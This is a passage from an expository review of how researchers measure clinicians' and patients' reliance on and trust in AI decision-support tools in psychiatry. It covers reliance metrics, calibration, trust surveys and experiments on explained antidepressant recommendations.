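The clinician and the tool disagree at first about 30 patients. After seeing the advice, the clinician switches to the tool's answer for 12 of the 20 patients the tool was right about, and for 4 of the 10 it was wrong about. She leaves all her other answers alone. Researchers could report her behaviour in any of these ways:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
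|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 86 ÷ 100 = 86% |
| Switch rate | Decisions changed to match the advice ÷ decisions that first differed from it | 16 ÷ 30 = 53% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
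| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

The agreement rate was 86%, but in 70 of the cases counted as agreement, the clinician had already given the same answer herself. The switch rate excludes those cases, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. Because researchers can calculate both rates without knowing the right answers, the rates are convenient in psychiatry but can't show whether following the tool was wise.

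Over-reliance and under-reliance do take the right answer into account, but the 70% for over-reliance overstates how often the tool misled this clinician. In 10 of the 14 cases, she was wrong before she saw the advice, and the tool only confirmed her mistake. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) for this reason in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). The two rates include only cases in which the person and the tool first disagreed and one of them was right. Someone who always follows the tool gets 100% for RAIR and 0% for RSR, and someone who never follows it gets the reverse.

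Papers define over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Their formula counts only the right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI's advice, and divides by all cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. By that formula, the clinician's over-reliance is 4 out of 30, or 13%, instead of 70%. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires checking the denominators first.

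When the decision is a number, such as a patient's risk of relapse, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

If a clinician first estimates a 20% risk, the tool gives 40% and the clinician moves to 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points between her estimate and the tool's, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its number. The measure doesn't show whether her new estimate is more accurate.

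Schemmer and colleagues tested their two rates in an online experiment with 200 people, who tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict. The other half also saw the words that had most influenced it, a form of feature attribution. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. RAIR was 30% without the highlighted words and 39% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR hardly differed (72% without and 69% with).

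Participants also rated four statements about trust, adapted from research on buyers and sellers, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them. Judged by the questionnaire alone, the explanations would have appeared to have no effect.

A study that used only RAIR could also be misleading, because RAIR doesn't measure how often people keep their own right answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw feature attributions, but they kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation.

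Stated trust predicts behaviour to some extent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. A low score may therefore come from someone who checks the advice carefully, which most hospitals would want.

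Behavioural measures also have problems. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people who have already committed to an answer may stick to it, and that in much real work nobody records a first answer without the tool. For example, a VHA clinician who reviews a veteran on the REACH VET list already knows that the veteran has been flagged.

Participants in experiments also usually have little at stake. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people with more to lose tended to defer more to an AI system when it was wrong, so low-stakes experiments may underestimate over-reliance. In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, the participants were lay people or online workers, and about half the research teams acknowledged this as a limitation. Most of the studies measured reliance in a single session, so they could not show whether people learn to recognize when a tool is likely to fail.

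### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Researchers can also ask people after each decision how sure they are, from 0 to 100%, and then compare the answers with how often they were right. If a clinician's confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the decisions she is 80% sure of will be right. The simplest measure is:

calibration gap = average confidence − percentage of decisions that were right

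If a clinician is 85% confident on average but right 65% of the time, her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 20 percentage points. This gap is false confidence. If an explanation raises her confidence to 90% and her accuracy stays the same, the gap grows to 25 points, even though she may well say the explanation helped.

A clinician's average confidence can match her overall accuracy even when her confidence in individual decisions is badly off. Suppose she is 90% sure about ten patients and right about five of them, and 50% sure about another ten and right about nine. Her average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the gap between them is zero, yet she is most confident where she is least accurate. To detect this, researchers group the decisions by confidence, find the size of the gap in each group and average the sizes, giving larger groups more weight. This average is the calibration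 error, which is 40 percentage points here.

The Brier score is another common measure, and it can be calculated without groups. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where confidence is a fraction and outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The clinician scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying "50%" every time.

The same methods work for trust in a tool if researchers ask how likely its advice is to be right. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the tool's actual chance of being right. Some researchers use people's confidence in their own decisions as a stand-in for trust, but the two are different. A clinician can be very confident because she has decided that the tool is wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study in which Cabitza and colleagues asked 13 radiologists how confident they were in their readings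 of knee images, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

### When more trust makes decisions worse

Suppose an explanation makes clinicians follow right advice 95% of the time instead of 80%, and wrong advice 80% of the time instead of 40%. Assume that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right decision, as it does when there are only two possible answers. The effect on 100 decisions then depends on how accurate the tool is:

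| Tool's accuracy | Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| 80% | Yes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| 60% | No | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| 60% | Yes | 57 | 8 | 65 |

The explanation leads to four more correct decisions with the better tool and seven fewer with the worse one. The agreement rate rises in both cases, from 72% to 92% with the better tool and from 64% to 89% with the worse one, so a researcher who measured only agreement would report a success both times.

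If the tool is right in a fraction *p* of cases, the explanation adds 0.15*p* correct decisions per case by making people follow more right advice, and loses 0.40(1 − *p*) by making them follow more wrong advice. The two are equal when *p* is 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 73%. In general:

break-even accuracy = rise in following wrong advice ÷ (rise in following wrong advice + rise in following right advice)

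This explanation leads to more correct decisions above 73% and fewer below it, so a rise in trust is not in itself an improvement.

Even with the better tool, clinicians were worse at telling good advice from bad when they saw the explanation. They followed right advice 40 percentage points more often than wrong advice without the explanation, but only 15 points more often with it. The 80 correct decisions they made with the explanation were also no more than they would have made by accepting every recommendation. With the worse tool, clinicians who saw no explanation made 12 more correct decisions than they would have by always following the tool, while those who saw the explanation made only five more.

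The break-even point depends on how often rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision. A psychiatrist who rejects a poor antidepressant recommendation may choose another drug that is no better. If rejecting wrong advice led to the right decision only half the time, the explanation would do less damage and the break-even point would fall to about 57%. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equal, although missing an imminent suicide attempt is far worse than making an unnecessary phone call.

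Schoeffer and colleagues show that how often people follow a tool's advice indicates little by itself about how accurate their decisions are. If a tool is right 70% of the time and people follow it 70% of the time, their decisions could be anywhere from 40% correct, if all the advice they reject is right, to 100% correct, if they reject only the wrong advice. If they can't tell right advice from wrong, 58% of their decisions should be correct on average.

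In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

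*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the losses caused by relying on a tool too much or too little from other losses in people's decisions. This matters in practice because telling clinicians how accurate a tool is might correct how often they follow it without helping them recognise which recommendations are wrong.

### What healthcare studies measure

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) is the best overview of current practice. It covers 82 studies in which people tried out explanations from working AI models, and excludes studies in which a person simulated the AI. About 30 studies measured trust, 20 of them with closed questions such as rating scales. Twenty-two studies measured people's confidence in their decisions, and 23 compared their performance with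 known right answers.

Most of the research teams wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. Two papers that both report higher trust may therefore have measured different things.

Behaviour got less attention. Six studies measured how much people changed their decisions after seeing an explanation, and another four measured how often people agreed with the system or how much their view of its results changed. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues classify all ten as measuring "explanation power". They use "reliance" for willingness to hand control to the machine, and found that only two studies measured it. Readers who take "reliance" in its ordinary sense could wrongly conclude that almost nobody had studied whether people follow these tools.

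Thirty-three studies examined understanding, more than any other subject, but researchers usually just asked people whether they understood. Only two studies used questionnaires to test people's picture of how the system worked. This is a serious gap, because people with the false sense of understanding that Babic and colleagues warn about would say they understood, and their answers would be counted as successes.

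The studies were also small, with 34.5 participants on average, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues think such samples are too small for meaningful conclusions and recommend thorough interviews when researchers can't recruit enough people. The experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, but few were experts in the task. The field thus has large behavioural experiments on lay people and small studies of clinicians, many of which rely on questionnaires.

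Only five of the 82 studies fall under psychology. One of them, on software that assesses anxiety from speech, tracked how people's trust changed from case to case and whether the software was right each time. This comes much closer to measuring calibrated trust than a single rating at the end does.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a wider review, similarly found that 57 of 140 studies measured trust, and 41 of those 57 relied mainly on self-reports. Some newer work combines methods. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 health professionals, most of them nurses, evaluated 21 written descriptions of hypothetical patients. The researchers examined a three-question trust score together with whether participants accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation.

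### What counts as a right decision in psychiatry

Over-reliance, under-reliance, RAIR, RSR and the calibration measures all require someone to know the right answer. That is easy with hotel reviews, because the researchers know which ones are fake. In psychiatry, researchers commonly have several specialists judge each vignette and treat the answer they agree on as right. Jacobs and colleagues, for example, scored clinicians' choices of antidepressant by whether they matched a consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

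Using expert judgement as the standard is reasonable when the question is whether a tool brings ordinary clinicians closer to specialist practice, but it is less satisfactory as a measure of whether an assessment is correct. If the experts are wrong about 10 of 100 patients and a tool is right about all of them, the tool will score 90%. Clinicians who follow it in those ten cases will appear to over-rely on it, and those who reject it will appear to show good judgement. If the tool instead learned from similar experts and repeats their mistakes, clinicians who follow it into those mistakes will be scored as correct.

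A consensus can also hide disagreement. If three of five experts choose sertraline and two choose mirtazapine, scoring by majority counts mirtazapine as a wrong answer. Researchers could give partial credit instead, 0.6 for sertraline and 0.4 for mirtazapine. They could also use only vignettes on which the experts strongly agree, but those are likely to be easy cases, where explanations matter least if Rahman and colleagues are right.

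More detailed labels could also improve how trust is measured. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a radiology study by Cabitza and colleagues distinguished "gold standard" labels, which only classify a case as positive or negative, from "diamond standard" labels, which also record the reason for the classification and the level of confidence in it. In a psychiatric study, diamond standard labels would let researchers check whether clinicians disagree with the consensus mainly where the experts were unsure.

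Another option is to plant errors that nobody would defend, such as recommending a drug that caused the patient a severe reaction. A clinician who follows this advice is clearly relying too much on the tool. But a clinician who catches an obvious error may still miss a subtler one, so the experiment would probably overstate how safely she uses the tool.

A patient's outcome can't show that a particular treatment choice was right. If a patient recovers on sertraline, nobody learns whether she would have recovered faster on mirtazapine. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing groups. Researchers could randomly give some clinicians a tool with explanations and others the same tool without them, then compare how the patients in each group did, without deciding who was right about any one patient.

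Nine of the studies in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review instead measured whether clinicians agreed with each other. More consistent care is a sensible aim, but a persuasive tool can also lead clinicians to agree on a wrong answer.

Language models complicate the scoring further. Raees and Papangelis point out that the usual measures were mostly developed for tasks with one right answer and advice that people either accept or reject. A treatment plan from a language model might name a suitable drug, suggest too high a starting dose and leave out a warning about alcohol. A clinician who keeps the drug, lowers the dose and doesn't notice the missing warning has judged the drug and dose advice well but relied too much on the tool for warnings. A single accept-or-reject score can't record both.

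## Effects on the trust people report

Patients and staff in psychiatric services report slightly more trust in AI tools after reading a short description of how such tools work. The evidence comes from two randomised surveys in Denmark. Both tested only general information about the tools, and participants never saw a tool's result for a patient or the reasons for it.

### What a short description does

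For *Patient trust in the use of machine learning-based clinical decision support systems*, Perfalk, Bernstorff and colleagues invited 6,000 randomly chosen psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region to an online survey in May 2023, and 992 completed it. The software assigned them to three groups based on the fraction of a second at which they opened the link. One group read four slides about decision support based on machine learning. Another read four slides about how psychiatric staff make decisions without it, to check whether any friendly material from the hospital would raise trust. The third group read nothing.

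Everyone then rated nine statements from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the ratings of three favourable statements (for example, that the psychiatric services can use these models safely) into a trust score. They combined the ratings of five unfavourable statements (for example, that the models will increase the risk of error) into a separate distrust score. They analysed the remaining statement, about explanations, on its own.

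*Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services* (2025) describes a survey of staff in the same region with the same three kinds of group. Of the 2,838 people invited, 780 took part. The table shows how the people who read about AI differed from the others, in points out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Patients | Staff |
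|---|---|---|
| Trust, compared with reading about ordinary decisions | +5 (1 to 9) | +5 (2 to 9) |
| Trust, compared with reading nothing | +4 (1 to 8) | +5 (2 to 11) |
| Distrust, compared with reading about ordinary decisions | −3 (−5 to −1) | −4 (−7 to −1) |
| Distrust, compared with reading nothing | −4 (−8 to −1) | −3 (−6 to −1) |

Patients who read about ordinary decisions trusted AI no more than patients who read nothing, so it was the content of the AI slides that increased trust. The increase was small, about half a point on each of the three trust statements. If the answers followed a bell curve, there would be about a 55% chance that a patient who had read the AI slides gave a higher rating than one who had read nothing, compared with 50% if the slides had no effect. The slides took people less than two minutes to read, so one would expect a small effect.

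The wording of the slides affects how to interpret the result. Patients read that a computer could learn from, for example, 10,000 old medical records to suggest a diagnosis. They then read an imagined conversation between a doctor and someone the doctor has been treating for anxiety. The doctor mentions that a computer program has suggested depression, agrees with the suggestion and asks to go through some questions. The patient has been wondering about depression too. Neither asks why the program suggested it or disagrees with it. The last slide assured patients that staff could use such models only once the models had been shown to work reliably, and that health professionals would always make the final decision.

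Patients may therefore have reported more trust because they understood the technology better, or because the hospital had promised them that it was safe. The answers to individual statements fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. Worry that the models would increase the risk of error changed the most, falling by about 0.8 points out of 10. Worries about dependence on the models, inequality and mistakes in the patient's own record changed too little to rule out chance. A further group that read only the promises would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

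The survey also measured trust within minutes of patients seeing the slides, and Perfalk and colleagues accept that the effect may not last. No tool made an error, so the results can't show whether an error would lower patients' trust. The same slides would presumably have raised trust in an unreliable tool just as much.

Only 17% of the invited patients completed the survey. The researchers also excluded patients under coercive treatment, who may have more reason than most to be wary of a new tool used by psychiatric staff. Compared with reading nothing, reading the slides raised the 0-to-30 trust score by 1.9 points among patients with depression, anxiety and related disorders, but by only 0.4 among those with psychotic and other disorders. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, slides like these raise trust least among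 some of the patients who already have little trust in services.

### When doctors get more detail

American doctors showed no clear benefit from a longer description. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a preprint published in September, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 specialists in family or internal medicine between May 2023 and January 2024. The doctors read about an invented tool called MedAssist and a 33-year-old woman who, depending on the version, had symptoms of depression and might need an antidepressant, or had symptoms of ADHD and might need a referral.

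Some doctors read five sentences about MedAssist, covering how the hospital used it, how to operate it and which records it drew on. Others read ten sentences, which also covered where and on what data its developers had trained it, and gave its AUC, a common measure of how well a model tells two groups of patients apart. The extra detail had no statistically significant effect on doctors' confidence or on how much they thought the tool improved care, although the researchers had predicted it would raise both. It also didn't change their answers to the study's other questions, including those about trust in the tool.

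One result came close to statistical significance. Doctors who read the longer description agreed slightly more strongly that they were confident in their decision, by 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.024. It rose to 0.072 after the researchers adjusted for testing three outcomes, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

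The preprint's abstract and results section also give different p-values for the other results, on doctors' previous experience with AI. Doctors with such experience reported greater benefits from MedAssist, both to their confidence and to the care they gave. The adjusted p-values are 0.042 and 0.006 in the abstract but 0.021 and 0.003 in the results section, exactly half. The lower pair follows from the unadjusted figures in the preprint's table and its stated method, a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give the higher pair. All four are below 0.05, so the finding is statistically significant either way. However, it shows only an association, because the doctors weren't assigned their experience with AI. The experienced doctors also didn't rate the tool as more trustworthy.

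The American and Danish experiments made different comparisons, so their results do not necessarily conflict. The Danish surveys compared some information about AI with none, whereas every doctor in the American study knew what the tool was for and what records it used. The first few sentences of information may account for most of the effect on trust. The American description also added facts, while the Danish slides offered reassurance, and a fact such as the AUC should raise trust only if it is favorable.

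The American study was also too small to rule out an effect like the Danish one. A gain of 5 points in 100 would be 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The longer description raised perceived improvement in care by an estimated 0.04 points, but judging from the p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to +0.23. So the study is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. In an earlier pilot study by Kim and colleagues, a slightly more detailed description did improve patients' comfort and confidence. They suggest that busy doctors may get less from another paragraph because they already have too much to read.

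The decision seemed to matter more than the length of the description. Doctors considering the antidepressant were less inclined to trust MedAssist to give consistent recommendations for all patients than doctors considering the referral were. The researchers treat prescribing as the riskier decision, which would explain the difference. But the two decisions also involved different conditions, and doctors may think software is worse at judging depression than ADHD.

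### The effect of the AI label

People may trust advice less because they believe it came from AI, whether or not it comes with reasons. In a Canadian experiment, 83 psychiatrists and trainees read notes from four appointments with an invented patient who had depression and social anxiety. Next to each note were a short summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told some participants that AI had produced these and the others that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them. The text was identical. Participants rated it from 1 to 5, with these averages:

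| | Told it came from a psychiatrist | Told it came from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.48 | 3.07 |
| Correct recommendations | 3.61 | 3.13 |
| Incorrect recommendations | 1.86 | 1.75 |

The AI label lowered ratings, although the researchers had expected it to raise them. The exception was incorrect recommendations, where the difference was small and could be due to chance. Because everyone saw the same material, the result shows an effect of the label, not of explanation, and doesn't show whether adding reasons would offset the drop.

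The quality of the advice affected psychiatrists' ratings far more than its labeled source did. They rated correct recommendations 3.37 on average and incorrect ones 1.80. One of the incorrect recommendations was to lower the dose of a drug on which the patient was still improving.

The label also had less effect when participants had to check something. It made a clear difference to how useful they found a summary, a smaller difference to how accurate they thought it was, and no detectable difference to whether they thought it included the important information. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists rely on a general impression of AI when they aren't examining the material closely. The pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is tentative. If it holds up, giving clinicians something to check might reduce prejudice against a good tool.

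Part of the preference may have been for someone who knew the patient, rather than for humans in general. The alternative to AI was the patient's own psychiatrist, who would know things about her that weren't in the notes. Comparing AI with a psychiatrist who had never met her would have tested the effect of the label more fairly.

Patients make similar distinctions. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults in the summer of 2024. Participants read six medical scenarios, including one that recommended a psychiatric evaluation because of risk factors for depression. The recommendations came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a risk calculator or a doctor using AI. Across the six scenarios, the odds of trusting rather than distrusting the recommendation were 41% lower for a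 doctor using AI, and 35% higher for a doctor alone, than for a doctor using a calculator.

A doctor with a calculator was the most popular choice in every scenario except depression, where 42% of participants preferred a doctor alone, 40% a doctor with a calculator and 18% a doctor with AI. Depression was also among the scenarios in which participants trusted the recommendation least, whatever its source.

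The survey can't show whether this result reflects greater trust in explainable tools. Before the scenarios, participants read that risk calculators "can easily explain how they get to the risk prediction" and that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". But they also read that calculators use simple maths while AI learns patterns from large amounts of data, and any views they already held about AI could also have influenced their answers. To separate these influences, the survey would have had to describe some of the AI tools as explainable, or some of the calculators as not explainable.

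### What patients and parents ask for

Danish patients very much wanted explanations. They gave a median rating of 10 out of 10 to the survey statement that it was important to them to be able to get an explanation of the basis for a model's treatment recommendation, and at least three-quarters rated it 8 or more. Patients who had read the AI slides rated it about 0.4 points higher than those who had read nothing. General information about the technology evidently did not replace the wish to know the reasons for a particular recommendation, and may have strengthened it.

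However, it is easy to agree with such a statement, and probably few patients would say they don't care about reasons. The answers also don't show that an explanation would make patients trust a tool more. Some might trust it less if they learned that it had relied on an old diagnosis they disputed.

Rossi and colleagues asked participants an open question about their concerns with doctors using AI. Only 1.8% of the answers were mainly about transparency, while 8.5% were about accuracy and errors, and 31% expressed no further concerns. The researchers put each answer into a single category, so they will have missed some people who mentioned transparency in passing. Even so, most people seem to value explanations when asked about them, but few bring them up themselves.

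Gunlicks-Stoessel, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescent, parent, and provider attitudes toward a machine learning based clinical decision*, showed focus groups a prototype that recommends treatment for adolescent depression. It uses questionnaires and interviews to predict how a young person would do with cognitive behavioural therapy, the antidepressant fluoxetine or both. The page that families see shows the recommended treatment and the questionnaire scores but doesn't explain how the scores led to the recommendation. Adolescents, parents and therapists all wanted that explanation. One adolescent complained that, despite its statistics, "it doesn't tell me how they came to the conclusion."

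The nine adolescents and eleven parents differed in what they trusted. Parents tended to trust the tool because it was based on research, and some thought better of a therapist who used it. Adolescents trusted a trained, experienced professional more than a new algorithm. Both groups would trust the recommendation more if the professional agreed with it. The imagined doctor in the Danish slides also agreed with the tool's recommendation, so some of the trust those slides produced may have been trust in the doctor.

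Some of the adolescents didn't want their parents to see their questionnaire scores because they feared how their parents would react or what they would decide based on the scores. Studies of adults can easily miss this concern. Since the recommendation depends on those scores, a full explanation on a shared screen could reveal what a teenager had hoped to tell only the therapist. Gunlicks-Stoessel and colleagues report that some adolescents would rather go through the results separately.

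Six other adolescents and their parents then used the tool in real appointments. Adolescents and parents each gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5 for being easy to understand and 3.6 for containing helpful information, but they did not rate their trust in it. All six families chose therapy and medication together, including one for whom the tool had recommended medication alone. For four of the families, the tool had listed all three options as suitable, so choosing one of them was only weak evidence of trust. The focus-group families came from an earlier treatment trial and had agreed to be contacted about more research, so they were probably more receptive to a research-based tool than most families.

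### When clinicians see the reasons for a result

Studies of clinicians who see explanations of individual results have mixed findings. Of the ten studies in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review, five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that they could increase or reduce it. None of the ten was about mental health care. The search ended in March 2023, so the review omits later studies.

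These counts suggest that explanations usually help, but the studies vary too much to simply count them. In one of the five positive studies, Evans and colleagues asked pathology professionals whether explanations had increased their trust. About 70% agreed and 10% disagreed. In another, Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who saw AI results as more explainable were more inclined to trust and use them. Both studies measure what clinicians think explanations do for them, and clinicians can be wrong about that. A doctor who already likes AI may well find its results easier to understand.

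In a more direct comparison, Gaube and colleagues showed 223 doctors X-rays with and without marks that pointed to the reason for the advice. The marks made no meaningful difference to how confident radiologists or other doctors were in their own diagnoses. This is the most informative of the three studies that found no effect. Of the other two, one involved two physicians and was mainly an attempt to develop a way of measuring trust, and the other was Cabitza and colleagues' study of radiologists' confidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

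Naiseh and colleagues ran the two studies with results in both directions, both on prescribing in cancer care. In the later one, 41 practitioners most easily understood explanations that used similar past cases and counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the tool to recommend something else. Several were reluctant to use the tool at all because its reasoning took so much effort to follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tend to raise trust, and that complicated or contradictory ones can reduce it.

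In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five psychologists from a nine-person screening team at a Danish online therapy clinic use a prototype that gives reasons for its predictions. The psychologists tried it on four invented patients and thought aloud. The tool uses questionnaire answers and background facts to predict whether a person needs the treatment programme for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

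The prototype was designed to be easy to follow. It combines the answers from each questionnaire into a score, much as clinicians do by hand, and then turns the scores into probabilities. It repeats the calculation 100 times with a random 5% of the model switched off, and the screen shows the results for each programme as a rounded shape. The shape's position shows how probable the programme is, and its width shows how much the estimates vary. Below the shapes, the screen shows the inputs that counted for and against the prediction.

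Kelly and colleagues describe trust as forming in stages. The psychologists began with some hope that AI would save time, then tried to understand what the screen showed, weighed the risks and finally decided what they would let the tool do. The researchers acknowledge that this order may partly reflect the interview, which moved from general attitudes to first impressions to questions about trust. Four of the five psychologists already used generative AI in their own lives, so a more sceptical team might have stopped at an earlier stage.

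The psychologists relied most on the shapes. They mixed up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the shapes correctly and said they would look more closely at a patient when the shapes overlapped. The list of reasons helped them most with a man who was afraid of bridges and heights. His questionnaire totals were all low, so they found him hard to classify. The tool predicted a specific phobia, mainly because he had answered yes when asked if he had one, an answer several psychologists had overlooked. They could immediately check this reason against his record, which clinicians cannot do with most explanations in psychiatry.

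They hesitated when the tool listed a background fact, such as not knowing which treatment to apply for, without indicating why it should matter. One psychologist wanted the tool to at least guess what explained the number. That is understandable, but such a guess could easily make a statistical pattern sound like a cause.

The psychologists trusted the tool most when its conclusion matched their own. One trusted it more after using it "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but then wondered whether both of them might be wrong. This doubt was reasonable because the researchers had trained the model on the treatments that psychologists at this clinic had chosen for 1,068 earlier patients. The model would therefore tend to repeat the team's mistakes, so its agreement with them was weak evidence that it was right.

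They trusted the tool to send clear cases on to an interview, but not to turn anyone away or make a diagnosis. They wanted to know that it took suicide risk into account, and all five missed having the patients' own written descriptions, which the prototype did not use. They also wanted figures on how well the tool worked. The researchers did not show any during the sessions, although they had some, including an average accuracy of 79% across the four programmes for patients who were not in the model's training data.

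By that point, the psychologists had formed a view of the tool from its screen and four invented patients. One disagreed with some of the factors it gave for a phobia case but added, "that doesn't make me trust the model less". Continuing to trust it might be sensible if it was usually right, but the psychologist had no figures on how often it was.

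## Effects on decisions in experiments

Experiments on mental health decisions have yet to show a clear benefit from explanations. In the most direct test, psychiatrists and other prescribers were no better at choosing antidepressants with explained AI advice than with unexplained advice or no advice. In other branches of medicine, explanations have helped some specialists but have also made lay people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

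### Choosing antidepressants with simulated advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios online. Five showed only a description of the patient. The other twelve also showed a recommended drug and a list of the top five options, usually with an explanation. Each description included one medical reason to avoid certain drugs, one medical fact irrelevant to the choice and one antidepressant that had already failed.

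The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a model, so that they could control when it was wrong. Five experienced specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the worst choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice (1), and the most common rating became the drug's score. Advice was right if the recommended drug scored 1 and wrong if it scored 0. For a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for example, the wrong advice was venlafaxine, which is less suitable for such patients according to published guidelines. The advice was right in eight of the twelve scenarios.

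Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. A third group came with prescribing rules written by two specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep. The rest came with a placebo explanation, a single sentence stating that "recommendations are based on patients' ICD-9 codes" (standard diagnosis codes), which gave no information about the particular patient.

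*Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same 220 clinicians, explains why the experiment included a placebo. An explanation could influence people through its content or just by being there. If a feature-based explanation has the same effect as the placebo, an empty sentence, the content probably isn't responsible.

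Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it. The table shows their average scores in the twelve scenarios with advice. The last column combines the other two, giving scores with correct advice double weight because correct advice was twice as common.

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
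| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

No combined score was more than about 0.01 above what clinicians scored alone. Correct advice raised the average score by 0.027, a difference that could be due to chance, and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058. Because there were two correct recommendations for every wrong one, the effects cancelled out.

These scores are averages of the experts' ratings, so 0.357 means that the clinicians' typical choice fell between "worst" and "fair", not that they were right 36% of the time. That is surprisingly low for people who had typically prescribed antidepressants for ten years. The standard may partly explain this, because all five experts came from the northeastern United States, and clinicians trained elsewhere may have had defensible reasons to choose differently.

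### Too little reliance as well as too much

Clinicians in the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues lost much more by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice, although the researchers present their results mainly as a warning about over-reliance. When the simulated tool's advice was correct, clinicians averaged 0.384, while following it would have scored 1 each time. The tool alone would have scored 0.667, so clinicians would have almost doubled their overall score by accepting every recommendation.

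Clinicians had little reason to follow the tool's recommendations. The researchers labeled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants wouldn't form a general view of the tool's accuracy. Clinicians therefore couldn't learn across scenarios that the advice was usually right, and it is sensible to give an unknown program little weight. Someone who uses one tool every day could learn how often it is right.

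An experiment that prevents people from getting to know a tool probably underestimates how often they would follow its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Wrong advice had a small effect on Jacobs and colleagues' clinicians compared with these differences, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

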